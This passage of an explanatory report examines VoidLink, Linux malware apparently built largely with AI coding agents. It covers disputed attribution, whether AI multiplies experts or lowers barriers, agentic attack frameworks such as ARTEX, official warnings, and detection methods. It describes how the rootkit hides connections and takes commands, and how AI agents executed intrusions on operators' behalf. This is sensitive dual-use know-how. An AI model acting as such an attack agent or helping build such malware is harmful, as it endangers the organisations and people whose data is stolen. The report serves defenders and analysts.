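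VoidLink could also be a contractor's tool, either for authorised security tests or for intrusions on behalf of a government. Audit logs would suit both uses. But Talos uses the phrase "defense contractor grade" to describe the malware's features, and offers no evidence that a defence contractor built or bought it.

Later attributions added little. On 25 February, the South Korean security company S2W, in *VoidLink: Sophisticated Linux Malware Built by AI* (2026), judged from the C2 server and development environment that the developers operated in China, but it named no person or group. Malpedia's *UAT-9921*, an entry in an online catalogue of malware and the groups that use it, calls the group "China-nexus", meaning connected to China, whereas Talos had said only that the group knew Chinese. The entry also treats AI-assisted development as a characteristic of UAT-9921, although Talos had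 not determined how the developer and operators were related. As of early December 2026, no public report appears to have identified the developer or linked UAT-9921 to a known group or government.

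## March to December 2026: what the case showed about the scale of offensive capability

Nobody has publicly identified VoidLink's developer, so analysts have had to judge the developer's skill from the malware and the leaked files. They concluded that AI multiplies the output of other attackers who already know how to build malware, and lets less skilled attackers build malware that used to be beyond them.

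In January, Check Point Research (2026) argued that VoidLink showed how much more dangerous AI could be in the hands of a capable developer. It wrote that earlier solid evidence of AI-written malware had come mainly from inexperienced attackers, or from programs that largely copied the functions of open-source tools. Sysdig had already reached a similar view from the code alone, describing a skilled developer who used AI to work faster.

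Downing wrote that the barrier to "producing this level of capability has dropped". Elastic Security Labs argued more narrowly that someone who understands how rootkits work, but can't program the kernel, can now produce working ones by going back and forth with a model. That person is still not a beginner, because they must know what a rootkit should hide and notice when it fails, so the two claims are closer than they sound.

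### What would separate the two claims

The developer's earlier work would be the most useful evidence. If they had written kernel rootkits before coding agents existed, VoidLink would support the claim that agents multiply what experts can do. If they had never written one, it would support the claim that agents lower the barrier for novices. Researchers could also run a controlled trial in which experts and novices build something harmless but equally difficult, such as a kernel monitoring tool, with and without a coding agent.

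VoidLink doesn't allow such a comparison. Check Point Research credits the developer with deep security knowledge, but much of the apparent evidence is code and planning that a model helped produce. The developer started with some code and a C2 design, which suggests at least some experience. The open directory and the exploit compiled for a Mac suggest carelessness, but that doesn't rule out programming skill. Check Point's replication doesn't settle the matter either, because professional researchers did it with a finished specification.

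The best comparison is with the forum users in Check Point's March digest, who made unstructured requests for malware and mostly got relatively unsophisticated results. Access to a model was clearly not enough to produce something like VoidLink. VoidLink's developer differed from these users in having both a disciplined method and, by Check Point's account, security expertise. If the method explains most of the difference, many more people could soon get similar results, because a method can be copied or built into a tool, whereas expertise takes years to acquire.

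Check Point also warned that capable attackers leave few traces on open forums. It was therefore comparing many users, most of them unskilled, with a single known success.

The models available to attackers have also changed since then. In the March digest, a seller of attack tools complained that running a model on one's own hardware was "more of a burden than something productive". By November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was listing "cheap, capable open models" among the reasons attackers' costs had fallen, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

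### Which costs fall when code is cheap

A coding agent most directly reduces the work of building, adapting and replacing tools. An attacker who needs a new plugin can describe it instead of spending days writing it. Adapting a tool to another operating system also takes less work, and Cisco Talos found clear signs that VoidLink implants exist for Windows as well as Linux.

Attackers' ability to replace detected malware may matter most to defenders. When a security company publishes a description of malware, other companies can use it to detect that malware in their own products, and the attacker loses part of their investment. The attacker loses less if an agent can rewrite the recognisable parts in a few hours.

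Talos expects attackers to build on VoidLink's ability to compile rootkits on demand, developing frameworks that create new tools whenever an operator asks. That would be harder than what VoidLink's server does, which is the routine job of compiling existing source code for a particular kernel. A new tool needs new code that works the first time on a machine the attacker must avoid crashing.

Other parts of an attack depend little on writing code. Attackers still have to get in, and the intruders who used VoidLink did so with existing login details and known software flaws. Attackers also need servers, which investigators can find, and they have to keep their files and identities secret, which VoidLink's developer failed to do. Somebody also has to run the intrusion, deciding which machines matter and what to do when something breaks.

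### Later attacks reduced some of the remaining costs

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* describes attackers who used AI to run intrusions as well as to write code. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies, reaching tax records, patient files and electoral systems. The operator wrote 1,088 prompts, and an AI agent executed 5,317 commands in response, about five per prompt. The figures show how much routine work the agent took over, but not whether the operator could have done it alone, more slowly.

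Bissa Scanner, a platform for breaking into large numbers of websites, fits the multiplier claim better. Its operator used AI to understand and repair the scanner's code and to identify the most valuable victims. The scanner carried out the break-ins, and researchers confirmed more than 900 compromises.

EvilTokens, a phishing service sold to other criminals, is a better example of a lower barrier to cybercrime. Researchers judged with high confidence that AI had written its backend, the part that runs on the seller's servers. The service also uses language models to read a victim's stolen emails, up to 5,000 at a time, and draft fraudulent messages in the victim's style. Its customers need no knowledge of AI. But criminals were selling ready-made phishing kits long before language models, so AI has mostly improved an existing shortcut.

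Running an intrusion includes sorting through the stolen data. Markovic (2026), in *AI-powered infostealer picks out the most profitable parts of your stolen data*, reports that a data-stealing program called VOLTA sends what it takes to an AI model, which profiles the victim and ranks the data by value. VOLTA is a different kind of case from VoidLink because it uses AI while it runs, whereas VoidLink was built largely with AI, and malware can have either trait without the other.

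Setting up servers is getting easier as well. Trend Micro examined a botnet, a network of infected machines, whose operator controlled it by typing ordinary requests in Russian to an AI agent. The server code and the instructions for deploying it fitted into three text files, four pages when printed. An operator who lost a server could have an agent build another from the same files.

Even gaining access to systems may be getting easier. Check Point Research reported that attackers exploited a flaw in LMDeploy, software for running language models, within 12 hours of the public warning about it, although nobody had published a working exploit. Check Point thought this speed was consistent with attackers using AI to turn the warning into an exploit, but it had no direct evidence of this. In a clearer case, a researcher with an ordinary subscription to the model Claude found a 13-year-old flaw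 in Apache ActiveMQ, a widely used messaging program, and credited Claude with about 80% of the work.

### Official warnings in late 2026

These abilities took some time to show up in attacks. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

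Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the rise to agentic frameworks, programs in which AI models search for weaknesses and exploit them with little human help. Their makers had designed them for authorised security tests. The NCSC found that they worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run. However, none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

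The framework that caused the most concern was ARTEX, an open-source tool released in July. The FBI reported in a November alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), that some intruders using ARTEX had gone from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers used it to steal the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

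The FBI also said that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. This is the strongest official support for the lower-barrier claim, but Downing and Elastic had a different barrier in mind. ARTEX users run a tool that a capable developer has already built, so their success is weak evidence that they could direct an agent to create a new framework like VoidLink.

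British officials have put more weight on skill in at least one area, finding previously unknown flaws, which is harder than running a prepared tool against known ones. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote that AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals" was making large-scale discovery and exploitation of flaws more likely, The Record reported.

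On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) extended the warning from ARTEX to agentic frameworks in general. It said attackers had used them since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence. An executive order directs the FBI to use the new term, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

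The warning gives no count of incidents, and people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). The number of ARTEX control panels that operators had left visible on the internet is a better indication of scale. A search of data up to 24 November found 8,427. About 90% of them first appeared after ARTEX's developer had withdrawn the code on 8 October, which shows that the withdrawal achieved little once copies were circulating. Security researchers and authorised testers run some of these panels, so the total is not a count of attackers.

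Models have continued to improve since the attacks that prompted these warnings. Two AI models have solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaws. On 1 December, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

The agentic frameworks of autumn 2026 sent so many requests that defenders could easily detect them, a weakness VoidLink's developer had tried hard to avoid. The NCSC warned that future frameworks might emphasize stealth more.

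### How defenders can detect VoidLink

VoidLink hides well from an administrator who scans files or queries the infected machine, but some of its behaviour is hard to disguise. Its loader runs programs from memory while posing as a kernel process, and a real kernel process should not need to do this. Runtime monitoring tools, which watch programs as they run, can detect this behaviour and raise an alarm. Sysdig says the default rules of Falco, a free monitoring tool, already cover it. The implant checks for Falco and can act more cautiously if it finds it, but the loader has already run by then.

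Elastic Security Labs recommends refusing kernel modules without a valid signature and investigating any unexpected module on a production server. VoidLink's newest rootkit delays its hiding, but the system can still record that a module was loaded. That record is safest on another machine because VoidLink can erase local logs. The rootkit's disguise can also reveal it, since a server without an AMD processor shouldn't have a driver for AMD's memory encryption.

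The same approach works for eBPF. To hide connections from ss, VoidLink's eBPF program writes into another program's memory, using a function intended for debugging. Production servers rarely need that function, so its appearance in the system log is worth investigating. Elastic also recommends a setting that stops users without administrator rights from loading eBPF programs, but this would do little against VoidLink, whose rootkit needs those rights to run.

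Another method is to compare different views of the same system. If VoidLink's hiding fails or relies on an outdated list for just one of the tools netstat and ss, a connection will show up in that tool but not the other. If the hiding works for both, their results will match but omit the connection. Elastic therefore advises repeating such checks from a kernel the intruder can't have altered, for example by starting the machine from a separate disk.

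Another clue is that the rootkit discards the ping packets that carry its commands without answering them, while the server still answers ordinary pings. A monitor elsewhere on the network could notice the difference.

These methods work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the code. AI authorship matters more for signatures, which identify malware by fixed features such as names and pieces of text. Elastic published a signature based partly on function names and the false AMD description. A developer with a coding agent could change those with little effort, but the altered rootkit would still have to load into the kernel and interfere with the same tools.

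Infosecurity Magazine quoted Varadarajan, an advocate of deception-based defences, who suggested planting false vulnerabilities and system details to mislead a language model's reasoning. This might work against ARTEX, where a model makes decisions during the attack. It is unlikely to work against VoidLink's implant, which is compiled code that follows fixed rules, even if a model wrote them.

### The cases that nobody finds

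If VoidLink's developer had not left a directory open, Sysdig's estimate would have been the best public evidence in January that AI was involved, and the reports might still attribute the malware to a team.

VoidLink's discovery was typical. In May, Check Point Research wrote that every operation in its latest digest had come to light through the attackers' own mistakes or through monitoring by AI companies, never through the victims' defences. The known cases therefore over-represent careless attackers and those who use models that a company monitors. An attacker who protects their files and runs a model on their own hardware is much less likely to be discovered. There could be a handful of frameworks like VoidLink or a great many, and it is hard to tell which from the discovery of one.

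This also makes the argument about skill harder to settle, because researchers are least likely to count experts who cover their tracks.

Outsiders often can't check evidence from AI companies. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group linked to China had used its coding agent for espionage. The company had detected the activity through its own monitoring and published no technical traces that others could look for, and independent researchers disputed the report.

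By late 2026, victims were noticing more AI-assisted attacks themselves, because the popular frameworks generated so much conspicuous activity. But the FBI's signs of ARTEX include the word "artex" in file names and in the labels that programs attach to their web requests, so attackers who change the tool's name are harder to count.

Most of the VoidLink research came from Check Point, Cisco, Elastic, Sysdig and Ontinue, which all sell security products or services and so have a commercial interest in how serious VoidLink appears. Sysdig says in its analysis that its paying customers already have rules to detect the malware, and Downing's analysis appears on a page that advertises Ontinue's monitoring service. Some of the boldest language also came from these companies. Check Point wrote of a "new era" of AI-generated malware, and Sysdig called VoidLink's method of compiling rootkits "never-before-seen",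 although it had a close precedent.

The security companies' technical findings deserve more trust than their forecasts, because competitors examined overlapping samples and mostly agreed about what the malware does. Downing's prediction that defenders will see more implants built this way is reasonable, but one case can't show how many. The NCSC, which has no product to sell, has been more restrained, saying in November that ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.
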